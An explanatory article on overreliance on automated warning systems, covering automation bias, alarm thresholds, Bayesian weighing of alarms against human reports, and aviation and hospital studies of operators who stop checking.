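# Overreliance on automated warning systems and the discounting of other evidence

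## What a warning system does and how people come to depend on it

An automated warning system is a device or program that monitors data and raises an alarm when the data pass some limit. A household smoke detector is a simple example. Hospitals, airliners, power stations, air-defence units and intelligence agencies use much more complex ones. These systems are useful because people are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. People who work with them learn to look when the alarm sounds and to do other things when it does not. This habit becomes overreliance when people miss or dismiss evidence from other sources, including what other people tell them.

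Suppose a monitor on a hospital ward at night is tracking a patient's pulse, breathing and blood oxygen. All three are within their limits, and no alarm has sounded. But the nurse at the bedside is worried because the patient looks pale, seems vague and is slower to answer than two hours ago. The nurse phones the doctor on call, who is busy elsewhere. The doctor checks the monitor's record on a screen, sees normal numbers and decides to come later. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on how often this monitor stays silent while a patient gets worse and how often a nurse's worry turns out to be right.

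### From sensor to decision

A chain connects the patient's body to the doctor's decision: a sensor, a threshold, an alarm, somebody's attention, somebody's judgement, and an organisation that decides who does what in response. Any link can fail while the others work. Many of the early cases came from aviation, and *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a paper for NASA, collected several.

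A sensor can give a false reading. A Nord 262 airliner leaving Los Angeles carried a device that detects loss of engine power and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. It did this to the right engine's propeller, although that engine had lost no power, because a hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism had broken. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft. The aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died. Even a sensor that works correctly can miss relevant evidence. The ward monitor cannot detect confusion or pallor, for example, but a nurse may notice them.

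The threshold is the level of evidence at which the system raises an alarm. Lowering it increases both the hit rate (the share of real events that set off the alarm) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless situations that set it off). Whoever sets the threshold bases it on which error they fear more. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, an interview study, the people who governed a hospital's alerts worried most that an alert would fail to appear when it should, and thought too few alerts were a greater risk than too many. The clinicians who received the alerts said so many were false that they had stopped trusting them and overrode most of them, whether or not they were appropriate.

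The alarm itself is a sound, light or message. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the 747, and pointed out that one fault can set off many of them, some superfluous and some misleading.

An alarm helps only if someone notices it. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and that the aircraft was descending in a slow spiral. The cockpit voice recorder picked up an altitude chime, and a radar operator who could see the altitude falling radioed an ambiguous question. Neither alerted the crew to the descent, and they flew into the ground with working instruments in front of them.

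Pilots can err by trusting a false warning or by disregarding a real one. As a Texas International DC-9 reached take-off speed at Denver, its stall warning began to shake the control column, although airspeed and pitch were normal. The crew believed the warning, abandoned the take-off and ran off the end of the runway, causing severe damage and some injuries. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before, yet Wiener and Curry thought they "probably had little choice" but to treat this one as real, since continuing meant taking a possibly unflyable aircraft into the air. In another case, a captain landed 61 knots above the reference speed and overran the runway after the ground proximity warning, which alerts pilots to dangerous closeness to terrain, had gone off three times.

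Organisations also set rules for how people respond to warnings. The captain's company had procedures that required corrective action after such an alert. A hospital decides whether a nurse's worry alone is enough to summon a doctor, and whether anyone may overrule the machine. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared how the US Army and Navy run their air-defence systems and concluded that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on training, doctrine and protocol.

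### The terms and where they came from

Researchers have a name for most of these failures. The ward gives an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an automated output without due regard to other available information | The doctor lets the normal readings settle the matter and asks the nurse nothing |
| Omission error | Missing an event because the system did not announce it | The patient is bleeding internally, no alarm sounds, and nobody acts |
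| Commission error | Acting on a wrong automated output although other information contradicts it | A faulty clip shows low oxygen, and the doctor treats it despite a normal blood test |
| Complacency | Monitoring a system or its raw data less than the situation requires, on the assumption that the system is working | Staff drop the hourly bedside check because the monitor has never failed |
| Compliance | Acting when the system raises an alarm | The nurse walks to the bed each time it sounds |
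| Reliance | Staying at ease when the system is silent | The nurse finishes the paperwork because nothing has sounded |
| Alert fatigue | Slower or rarer response after many false or useless warnings | After forty false alarms in a shift, the nurse silences the next without looking |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting an automated recommendation that one would accept from a person, or that is known to be better | The doctor shrugs off a program's sepsis warning but would have come for a colleague's |

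Compliance and reliance are ordinary behaviour, good or bad according to the system. The other entries describe faults, or are usually meant to.

Most of this vocabulary comes from aviation. Wiener and Curry observed in 1980 that alarms are a kind of automation. An alarm automates monitoring, so the computer monitors the pilot, whereas a pilot using an autopilot hands over control and monitors the computer. They asked when operators start to use a warning system as their primary means of detection rather than as a backup, and whether that is sound practice. They also noted that people ignore an alarm after learning from experience that it may be false.

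In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied what they called automation bias. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka divided it into errors of omission and commission, a distinction that writers on medicine and AI still use. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley contrasted two opposite faults: misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is neglect of it. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these alarms often occur because whoever set the threshold ignored the base rate, meaning how common the event is before any evidence comes in. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects the performance of the people left running it.

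*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both faults. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separated compliance from reliance. The distinction matters because a system can justify one without the other. If a monitor never misses a deterioration but often gives false alarms, its users have good reason to rely on its silence but not to comply with its alarms.

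Complacency and alert fatigue are widely used terms, but neither is well defined. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation-safety reference work, records the complaint that nobody has defined the word precisely and that using it gives an illusion of having explained an accident. That seems fair, because calling a crew complacent requires knowing how often they looked and how often they should have, and an accident alone doesn't show either. Medicine has a similar problem with alert fatigue, which hospitals mostly call alarm fatigue. A 2025 review, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, set out to produce one agreed definition and found it difficult because many publications offered only a loose description or no definition. The problem the term describes is real enough. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, 30 of 48 studies of alerts from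 wearable ward monitors reported negative effects, 14 reported positive effects, and four were mixed.

Recent research on AI also uses the concept of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extends it from cockpits to AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US military cadets with the general public, treats automation bias and algorithm aversion as paired problems. It notes that military discussion focuses more on automation bias because AI errors currently tend to look plausible. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the concept to a machine user, examining whether a language model that inspects software for security flaws relies too heavily on a conventional code-scanning tool's reports that code is safe.

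### Three ways to ignore evidence

Suppose the nurse on the ward also typed a note saying that the patient was pale and newly confused. The doctor might not open it. The doctor might skim it while thinking about the oxygen figures and miss the word "confused". Or the doctor might read and understand the note, but conclude that nurses often worry and monitors are rarely wrong. The doctor stays away in all three cases, so they look the same from outside.

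Strictly speaking, the doctor discounted the note only if the doctor took it in and gave it less weight than it deserved. Definitions in the literature often fail to separate this from never looking at the evidence. Skitka counts as commission errors both following a directive without verifying it, which is a failure to look, and following it despite contrary indications, which is quite possibly a failure to weigh them. She saw this problem and designed later studies that presented automated and other information equally prominently, to find out which failure was occurring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", which, read strictly, excludes the doctor who never opened the note.

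The distinction matters because these failures need different remedies. Requiring doctors to open every note, for example, does not help when a doctor already reads the notes and dismisses them. If the doctor never opened the note, the remedy is a quicker way to check, a duty to check, or time to do it. If a word failed to register, the problem may be the layout of the screen or the four other things the doctor was doing. If the doctor read the note and undervalued it, the remedy is figures on how often a nurse's worry precedes a real decline, or a rule that worry alone brings a doctor to the bed.

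*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about advice from AI. Someone who misjudges how often the system is right may need to see its accuracy record. Someone who knows how often it is right but still chooses badly may lack the motivation to process the information. Better incentives, a better display, or a requirement to decide before seeing the advice could help that person more.

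### When following the machine is right

It can still be right to follow a machine. Wiener and Curry report that after the US Congress required ground proximity warnings in 1974, far fewer airliners flew into terrain, both in the United States and worldwide, although pilots often denounced the device for its false alarms. A pilot would have been right to climb at every alert, even though the climb would often have been unnecessary. Even in Skitka's experiment on omission errors, students with an imperfect aid did better overall than those without one.

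A claim of overreliance needs a standard of comparison. By the usual standard, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out, people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. This standard is easy to apply after the fact, but it can mislead badly.

Suppose a monitor and a nurse disagree on 100 nights. The monitor is right on 80 of them and the nurse on 20, but the doctor can't tell which nights are which. A doctor who always sides with the monitor is wrong 20 times, and all 20 count as over-reliance by the usual standard, even though no other policy does better. A doctor who sided with the nurse on 20 nights chosen at random would be right on only 68 of the 100 on average: 64 of the 80 spent following the monitor, and 4 of the 20 spent following the nurse.

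Guo and colleagues propose to compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as

γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H),

the probability that the person's choice a matches the machine's recommendation y_AI, given that it differs from the human one, y_H. A person over-relies when their γ is higher than the rational decision-maker's. On the 100 nights just described the rational γ is 1, and the doctor who always follows the monitor does not over-rely at all.

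If the nurse's notes let a careful reader pick out the 20 nights on which the nurse is right, a rational doctor follows the monitor on the other 80 and gets all 100 right. A doctor who follows the monitor on a random 80 nights relies on it the right amount but gets only 68 right on average, fewer than the 80 she would get right by always trusting it. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, to separate it from reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall. They reanalysed three well-known experiments on AI advice and in each found sources of loss that the original interpretations had not accounted for.

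Counting nights also treats every error as equally bad, but on a ward a wasted visit takes ten minutes of the doctor's time, while a patient whose decline is missed may die. If the nurse has a one-in-five chance of being right, the doctor should probably go. The doctor in the opening scene could therefore be correct to believe the monitor and wrong to stay away. Guo and colleagues allow for this by scoring decisions on their payoff, so that more harmful mistakes count for more.

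Their framework assumes that the person has formed a view of the case before seeing the machine's recommendation. This suits an experiment, but not a doctor who opens the monitor record first, and even less a ward where no alarm sounded and nobody went to look, because then there is no human recommendation to compare with the machine's. To judge whether someone made an error of omission, we need to compare how often they looked with how often a sensible person would have looked, given how rarely the system fails, how bad a failure would be and how long a look takes.

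## How much an alarm, or its silence, should count

Suppose a guard post has a sensor along its fence and a lookout in a tower. An officer indoors receives the sensor's alarms and the lookout's reports, and decides whether to send a patrol. Attackers come in 1 of every 1,000 watch periods. The sensor raises an alarm in 95% of attacks and in 2% of periods without an attack. If the lookout reports movement and the officer does nothing, the officer may have given the report too little weight. That depends on how likely an attack was, given everything the officer knew.

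### Setting the threshold

Signal detection theory describes the trade-off between misses and false alarms. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In its example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. Any threshold will therefore miss some diseased eyes, flag some healthy ones, or both. Only a better test, with less overlap between the two groups, can reduce both errors at once.

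The best threshold depends on the base rate and on the costs. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox worked out the formula in 1954:

S = [P(no event) / P(event)] × [(B_quiet + C_false alarm) / (B_hit + C_miss)]

Here B_quiet and B_hit are the benefits of a correct silence and of a hit, and the two C terms are the costs of the errors. S is a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the event is real as if it is not. The alarm should sound whenever this ratio exceeds S.

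At the guard post, quiet periods outnumber attacks by 999 to 1. If a correct decision mattered equally in both cases, S would be 999, and the sensor should stay silent unless the evidence was overwhelming. But if a correct decision matters 500 times as much during an attack, S is 999/500, or about 2. The same rule applies to the officer, who should send a patrol whenever all the evidence together has a likelihood ratio above 2, which means a chance of attack above about 0.2%.

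People often keep the same threshold when the situation changes. Swets and colleagues describe early blood tests for HIV, whose manufacturers chose the thresholds for screening donated blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Infection rates ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to about 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If errors had done the same harm everywhere, the best value of S would have ranged from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

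People have thresholds too, and these vary. Swets and colleagues report that in the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracked ones. The technicians' hit rates and false alarm rates covered almost the whole range, because some called nearly everything cracked and others almost nothing. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, suggests that a publicised mistake can also shift a threshold. In 1987 the crew of the USS *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet without judging it hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The next year the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. McClelland's link between the two is speculation, and two incidents can't establish it, but many experiments show people moving their thresholds when the consequences of errors change. So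 the officer needs to know how readily this lookout reports things, since a report from someone who calls in every rustle is weaker evidence than one from someone who seldom calls.

### Combining the alarm with the lookout's report

Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack once some evidence has come in. It is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

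Before any evidence, the odds of an attack are 1 to 999. An alarm is 47.5 times as likely during an attack as during a quiet period (95% divided by 2%), so after an alarm the odds are 47.5 to 999, or a chance of about 4.5%. Counting cases gives the same result. In 100,000 watch periods, there are 95 alarms during the 100 attacks and 1,998 during the 99,900 quiet periods, so only 95 of the 2,093 alarms come during attacks.

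Now suppose the lookout also reports movement, as it does in 60% of attacks and 6% of quiet periods, a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds become 475 to 999, and the chance of an attack rises to about 32%. Without the sensor, the lookout's report would have raised the chance to only about 1%. Each source is weak by itself because attacks are so rare, but together they make an attack a serious possibility.

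### Why most alarms about rare events are false

The 4.5% is the alarm's predictive value, the probability that an alarm is true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that operators can learn this value from experience but never directly see the hit rate and false alarm rate that engineers measure. This is one reason operators and engineers disagree about how good a system is. Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, gives the example of a cargo scanner that catches 90 of 100 dangerous items and wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless ones. Its developers see a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, while its operators see 590 alarms, of which 85% are false.

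The problem gets worse as the event gets rarer. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that a detector of plastic explosives in luggage, with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, would have produced 5 million false alarms for every real bomb. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that radar that warns drivers of a crash has the same problem. Collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the warnings would be true, even with good sensors and a low false alarm rate.

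Even with a stricter threshold, most alarms can still be false. For half the guard post's alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to below 0.1% with no loss of hits. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that predictive value is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. Buyers have sometimes made the problem worse. According to Swets and colleagues, purchasers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers went along with it.

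A low predictive value is no reason to ignore an alarm. At the guard post, an alarm raises the chance of an attack 45-fold, to 4.5%, far above the 0.2% at which a patrol is worth sending. If wasting a patrol were much more serious, or missing an attack less serious, the officer might be right to finish another job first. Getty and colleagues tested how people handle this choice by having participants do a tracking task while an imperfect detector gave warnings. Participants received bonuses or penalties based on how accurately they tracked and how quickly they responded to the warnings. They responded quickly when the predictive value was high, slowly when it was low, and with a mixture of the two in between. Manzey and colleagues summarise the results as mostly quick responses when at least 39% of warnings were true, and mostly slow ones when only 25% were. Getty and colleagues found that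 these strategies were close to the best possible for the payoffs on offer, even though slow responses may look careless. However, this was a preliminary laboratory experiment, and operators in real work are not given a table of payoffs.

Silence, by contrast, becomes less reliable as faults become more common. Manzey and colleagues ran experiments that varied only how often faults occurred. When faults were rare, 10% of alarms were true and silence was correct 98% of the time. When faults were common, 90% of alarms were true, but silence was correct only 41% of the time. An operator who moves from a site where faults are rare to one where they are common, with the same equipment, should therefore trust its alarms more and its silence less.

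### What silence is worth

Suppose the lookout reports movement while the sensor stays silent. The chance of silence is 5% during an attack and 98% during a quiet period, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.05. Multiplying this by the lookout's ratio of 10 gives about 0.5, so the chance of an attack is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, half what it was before considering either source. On these figures, the officer can give the lookout's report full weight and still be right to stay indoors.

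The calculation assumes that the sensor would have caught 95% of attacks. But attackers may cut its cable or jam its signal, as Hamas did with sensors on the Gaza border in October 2023. Suppose they disable it well enough that only 10% of their attacks set it off. Silence is then almost as likely during an attack (90%) as during a quiet period (98%). The chance of an attack rises to about 0.9%, about 18 times the earlier figure, although the officer has heard the same report and seen the same screen.

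| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of attack | Send a patrol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% | No |
| Lookout's report, no sensor installed | 10 | 1.0% | Yes |
| Alarm alone | 47.5 | 4.5% | Yes |
| Alarm and lookout's report | 475 | 32% | Yes |
| Silence and lookout's report, sensor catches 95% of attacks | 0.5 | 0.05% | No |
| Silence and lookout's report, sensor catches 10% of attacks | 9.2 | 0.9% | Yes |

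How much the sensor's silence should count therefore depends on its hit rate against the particular threat. If the attackers can disable the sensor, its silence lowers the chance of an attack only from 1.0% to 0.9%, so the officer should give the lookout's report almost the same weight as if the post had no sensor.

The officer will rarely know which kind of attacker is out there. If one attack in five would come from people able to disable the sensor, its overall miss rate rises from 5% to 22%. The chance of an attack given the lookout's report is then about 0.22%, just enough to justify a patrol. Checking that the sensor still works would also help, because silence from a working sensor is much better evidence of safety.

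A published hit rate may come from trials in which nobody tried to defeat the device. Cazares says that test items must be representative of what the system will meet in use, which is hard to ensure when an opponent chooses the method. The lookout may have no measured hit rate at all. McClelland complains that forecasters are reluctant to track their accuracy, and found that unclassified US intelligence estimates relied heavily on words like "could", which are too vague to mark right or wrong. The officer may have a precise hit rate for the sensor that perhaps no longer applies, and only a general impression of the lookout's reliability.

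Like the nurse on the ward, a lookout may notice something that the machine cannot record. Swets and colleagues retell a story about a formula that is very good at predicting when people go to the movies. It gives an 84% chance that a certain professor will go tomorrow, but a colleague knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula's good record is of little use here, because it comes almost entirely from people who could walk. The real disagreement is often about whether a given human report resembles the broken leg. Swets and colleagues mention a patient's direct threat against a named victim, which is too rare to feature in formulas that predict violence, and report that specialists disagree about whether such a threat is comparable to the broken leg.

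### Two sources or the same source twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the sources are independent, meaning that once we know whether there is an attack, knowing what one source did doesn't help us predict the other. The 32% chance of an attack after both an alarm and a lookout's report depended on this. Suppose instead that deer near the fence both set off the sensor and attract the lookout's attention, so that the lookout reports movement in 30% of false alarms rather than 6%, and still in 60% of attacks. After an alarm, the report then has a likelihood ratio of only 2 and raises the chance of an attack to about 9%. If the lookout is repeating what the sensor's screen shows, the report adds no information and the chance stays at 4.5%.

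Duplicate sensors can mislead even more. If two independent sensors, each as good as the first, both sounded, the chance of attack would rise to 69%. But if they run the same software on the same data, they will make the same mistakes, and the chance is still 4.5% when both sound. The same applies to silence. If two independent sensors were silent, the chance of attack given the lookout's report would be about 1 in 38,000. But if both sensors send their signals through one cable, an attacker who cuts it silences both, so the second sensor's silence adds no reassurance.

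People can share assumptions as well as data. If three analysts each conclude that no attack is coming, and all three started from the belief that the enemy doesn't want a fight, the officer effectively has one opinion. A report from someone who doesn't share that belief, or who has been looking at something else, could be worth more than a fourth report based on the same belief.

A second check can be very valuable if it is separate from the first. Cazares adds a second scanner that examines only the 590 items flagged by the first. It confirms 88 of the 90 dangerous ones and clears 475 of the 500 harmless ones, so 78% of the final alarms are true instead of 15%, though two more threats are missed. This result depends on the second scanner clearing nearly all the harmless items that the first one flagged. If the same dense packaging triggered false alarms on both machines, and the second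 cleared only 250 of the 500, just 26% of the final alarms would be true.

Statistical prediction rules are formulas, built from past cases, that combine several pieces of evidence and count each one only for what it adds to the others. Swets and colleagues describe rules for judging whether prostate cancer had spread. They measured accuracy by how often a rule would pick out the patient with advanced cancer from a pair in which only one had it, so guessing would score 50%. Age alone scored 58%. Adding a blood test raised this to 74%, then a tissue score raised it to 81%, and features of a scan raised it to 86%.

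### The person and the alarm as one detector

A person and a machine can do better together than either does alone. In one study that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists judged whether abnormalities on mammograms were cancerous. On one measure of accuracy, they scored 81% unaided, a prediction rule using their own ratings of the images scored 85%, and the radiologists scored 87% when they saw the rule's estimate before deciding. The aided radiologists also worked through a checklist of features, which may account for some of the gain. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Weather forecasters who adjust a computer's predictions of temperature and rain consistently improve them, but the developers of one rule for predicting violence came to believe that clinicians' adjustments made it less accurate.

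Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an alarm mathematically as two detectors receiving noisy and partly overlapping information, with the person examining the data more closely when the alarm sounds. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this isn't the best threshold for the person and alarm together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the person responds to alarms and how much other work the person has.

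The guard post shows why. Over 100,000 watch periods, the sensor gives 2,093 alarms, 95 of them real. If the officer has only 600 patrols to send and picks alarms at random, the patrols will meet about 27 attacks. Now suppose a stricter threshold reduces the hit rate to 80% and the false alarm rate to 0.5%. The sensor then gives about 580 alarms, so the officer can respond to all of them. The patrols meet 80 attacks, about three times as many as before, even though the sensor detects fewer. With unlimited patrols, the original threshold would be better because they would meet 95 attacks instead of 80.

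The officer can also keep the original threshold and send patrols first to alarms that the lookout confirms. If the two sources are independent, the 600 patrols will then meet about 65 attacks instead of 27.

A busy operator may do better with a looser alarm threshold. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested an alerting system that produced four false alarms for every miss, and found that it improved accuracy and performance on a simultaneous task. They concluded that some extra false alarms can be justified because systems that tend to miss events appear to hurt performance. An operator who can't trust the system's silence has to keep watching the raw data, which leaves less time for other tasks.

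## Why people stop checking

People who trust a warning system when it is silent can gradually stop looking at the raw data. Suppose a nurse who is new to a ward visits every patient once an hour as well as watching the monitors. For weeks, the visits reveal nothing that the monitors hadn't already flagged. They also take time from drug rounds and paperwork, and somebody complains by morning if those are neglected. So the nurse skips a visit on a busy night, and later skips most of them. Nothing goes wrong, because the monitors are still working, and the nurse concludes that the visits weren't needed. By the time a monitor misses a patient's decline, nobody has looked at the patient for hours.

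This nurse has stopped collecting evidence but hasn't dismissed any. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls this weak automation bias. In strong automation bias, people know about contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. Much of the early research on the weak form used flight simulators, where researchers can choose exactly when an aid fails.

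### Eighty students with an imperfect aid

Skitka gave 80 students a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong directives, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

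The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Skitka's discussion in the NASA report gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but they missed 2.44 out of six, which is 59% accuracy. *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), an Aviation Today news article about the published version, gives a matching miss rate of 41%. It gives 65% as the share of wrong directives that students followed, so the NASA report probably used that figure for the wrong measure.

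The students with the aid still did better overall:

| Type of event | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid's directive wrong | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it got right and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. If they had kept treating it the same way, it would have stopped helping overall once it was wrong on about one event in five. This counts all errors equally, though some matter more than others in a real cockpit. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) state in the abstract of the published version, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, that people without the aid outperformed those with it. According to the NASA report's figures, that is true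 only of the events on which the aid failed.

Checking the gauges felt like a waste of time because the aid announced almost every event. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so catching every event without help meant looking at least every ten seconds, or about 400 times over the whole experiment. Those looks would reveal 78 events to a student without the aid, about one for every five looks, but only four unannounced events to a student with it, or one for every 100 looks.

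Skitka found no significant difference in how well students with and without the aid followed the target, and the two groups reported equal effort and difficulty. Either the aided students shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick without any measurable benefit, or they paid less attention overall.

Participants don't seem to have overestimated the aid. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who made more errors tended to agree that the aid made them more accurate and let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map (correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.66). But they answered these questions after the session, so they may have been describing what they had just done rather than what caused it. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts. The article also compares the aid to a teammate, since people tend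 to work less hard when they share a task.

### Airline crews and the wrong engine

Professional pilots have more reason to care about a missed gauge than students working for course credit, and one simulator experiment with airline crews is still widely cited. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes how twelve two-person crews from one airline flew the same series of short trips. Four crews used a paper checklist, and four used each of two electronic versions. The manual version required the crew to touch each item on a screen, after which the computer verified it. The automatic version checked most items itself and marked them complete, so the crew had to deal only with the rest.

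On the last flight, a fire warning came on for nine seconds just after take-off, with no other sign of fire. Both engines had lost power, the right one much more than the left. One of the four crews with the paper checklist wrongly shut down the left engine, as did two of the four with the manual electronic checklist and three of the four with the automatic one. The crews that kept both engines running had discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded in *Electronic Checklists* (1992) that a checklist can discourage crews from gathering information if it encourages them to read the aircraft's state from the list instead of from the aircraft's own systems.

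Later writers usually report this result as 75% against 25%. Jovchevski and colleagues, for example, write that 75% of pilots made the error with the automatic checklist, without mentioning that this was three crews out of four. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. If four of the eight crews were going to shut down the wrong engine whichever checklist they had, a random split would put at least three of those four in the automatic group about 24% of the time. An expert who sat in the cockpit also rated the crews with the automatic checklist highest for communication and decision-making, although those ratings covered more than the engine decision.

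Mosier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about crews who carried out procedures from memory. This suggests the problem is not specific to computers. Crews following a well-rehearsed routine can also go from the first sign of trouble to the final action without anyone checking the instruments.

In another simulation that Aviation Today describes, an alerting system gave pilots a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of fire that they could check. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, even though they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. Experience may not help much, since Jovchevski and colleagues cite a finding by Mosier and others that experienced pilots were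 more likely than inexperienced ones to miss events that the automation had not announced.

### Other tasks and a steady record

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested when people stop noticing that an automated monitor has failed. Forty people flew a simple simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. Its reliability stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

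After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose routine was always poor as well as people whose routine was always good, so a predictable record seems to matter in addition to a good one. This may be because people form an early impression of an aid and stop updating it unless the aid's behaviour changes.

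The effect disappeared when people had no steering or fuel to manage. They then caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. This fits the story of the nurse, who gives up the hourly visits because of the drug rounds and paperwork. It also suggests that a trial that gives people only one task may greatly overestimate how well they will monitor a system in ordinary work.

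People can neglect contrary evidence even when they have only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found automation bias in single tasks such as looking for cancer on scans and interpreting heart traces. The bias may depend on how much work a check involves. Noticing that a gauge has entered a red zone takes a moment, but reading a scan properly takes sustained effort, and a computer's answer lets people avoid some of it.

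### How the habit reinforces itself

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined these findings into one model of complacency and automation bias. In the model, a person's readiness to monitor less depends partly on the person and partly on how reliable and consistent the system is. When other tasks compete for attention, a person who is ready to monitor less checks the raw data less often or takes in less when checking. If the system then fails, the person is likely to make an error of omission or commission. If it works correctly, the lack of consequences strengthens the habit of not looking.

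Uneventful experience is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor misses a decline on one night in 1,000. A nurse who works 200 nights a year has an 82% chance of not working on any such night that year, and so of seeing no direct evidence that the monitor can fail. A nurse who has stopped visiting patients may learn even less, because some patients will decline and recover without anyone discovering the monitor's error.

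According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey expect more bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis, and when it doesn't show a confidence level for each case. They regard complacency and automation bias as responses to overtrust, or trusting a system more than it deserves. Skitka and Mosier put more weight on saving effort. The students' estimates of the aid's reliability seem to support the effort explanation, since people who thought it missed almost one event in five still left much of the monitoring to it. But trust could be something other than an estimate of reliability, such as a feeling that the aid has taken charge of the job, and the correlation with off-loading responsibility suggests this.

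### More checking before disobeying than before obeying

People are more likely to stop checking in some situations than in others. In *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems* (Günzler and Manzey, 2013), participants did several tasks at once, including a monitoring task with an automated assistant whose cues they could check against the raw data. The cues were correct 90% of the time in one group and 10% in the other. The uncertainty was the same in both groups, because always obeying the first assistant would lead to errors 10% of the time, as would always disobeying the second. But only the people with the less accurate assistant put much effort into checking, while the others mostly obeyed without looking at the raw data.

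On a hospital ward, this could be sensible, since a missed decline usually does more harm than a wasted visit. Günzler and Manzey tried to rule out this explanation by making the monitoring task low-risk and calling the system an "assistant" instead of an alarm. The pattern was almost the same as in an earlier, riskier experiment, which they took as support for a general bias towards going along with automation. That may be right, but people could also have brought a habit from everyday life, where ignoring an alarm is usually the worse mistake.

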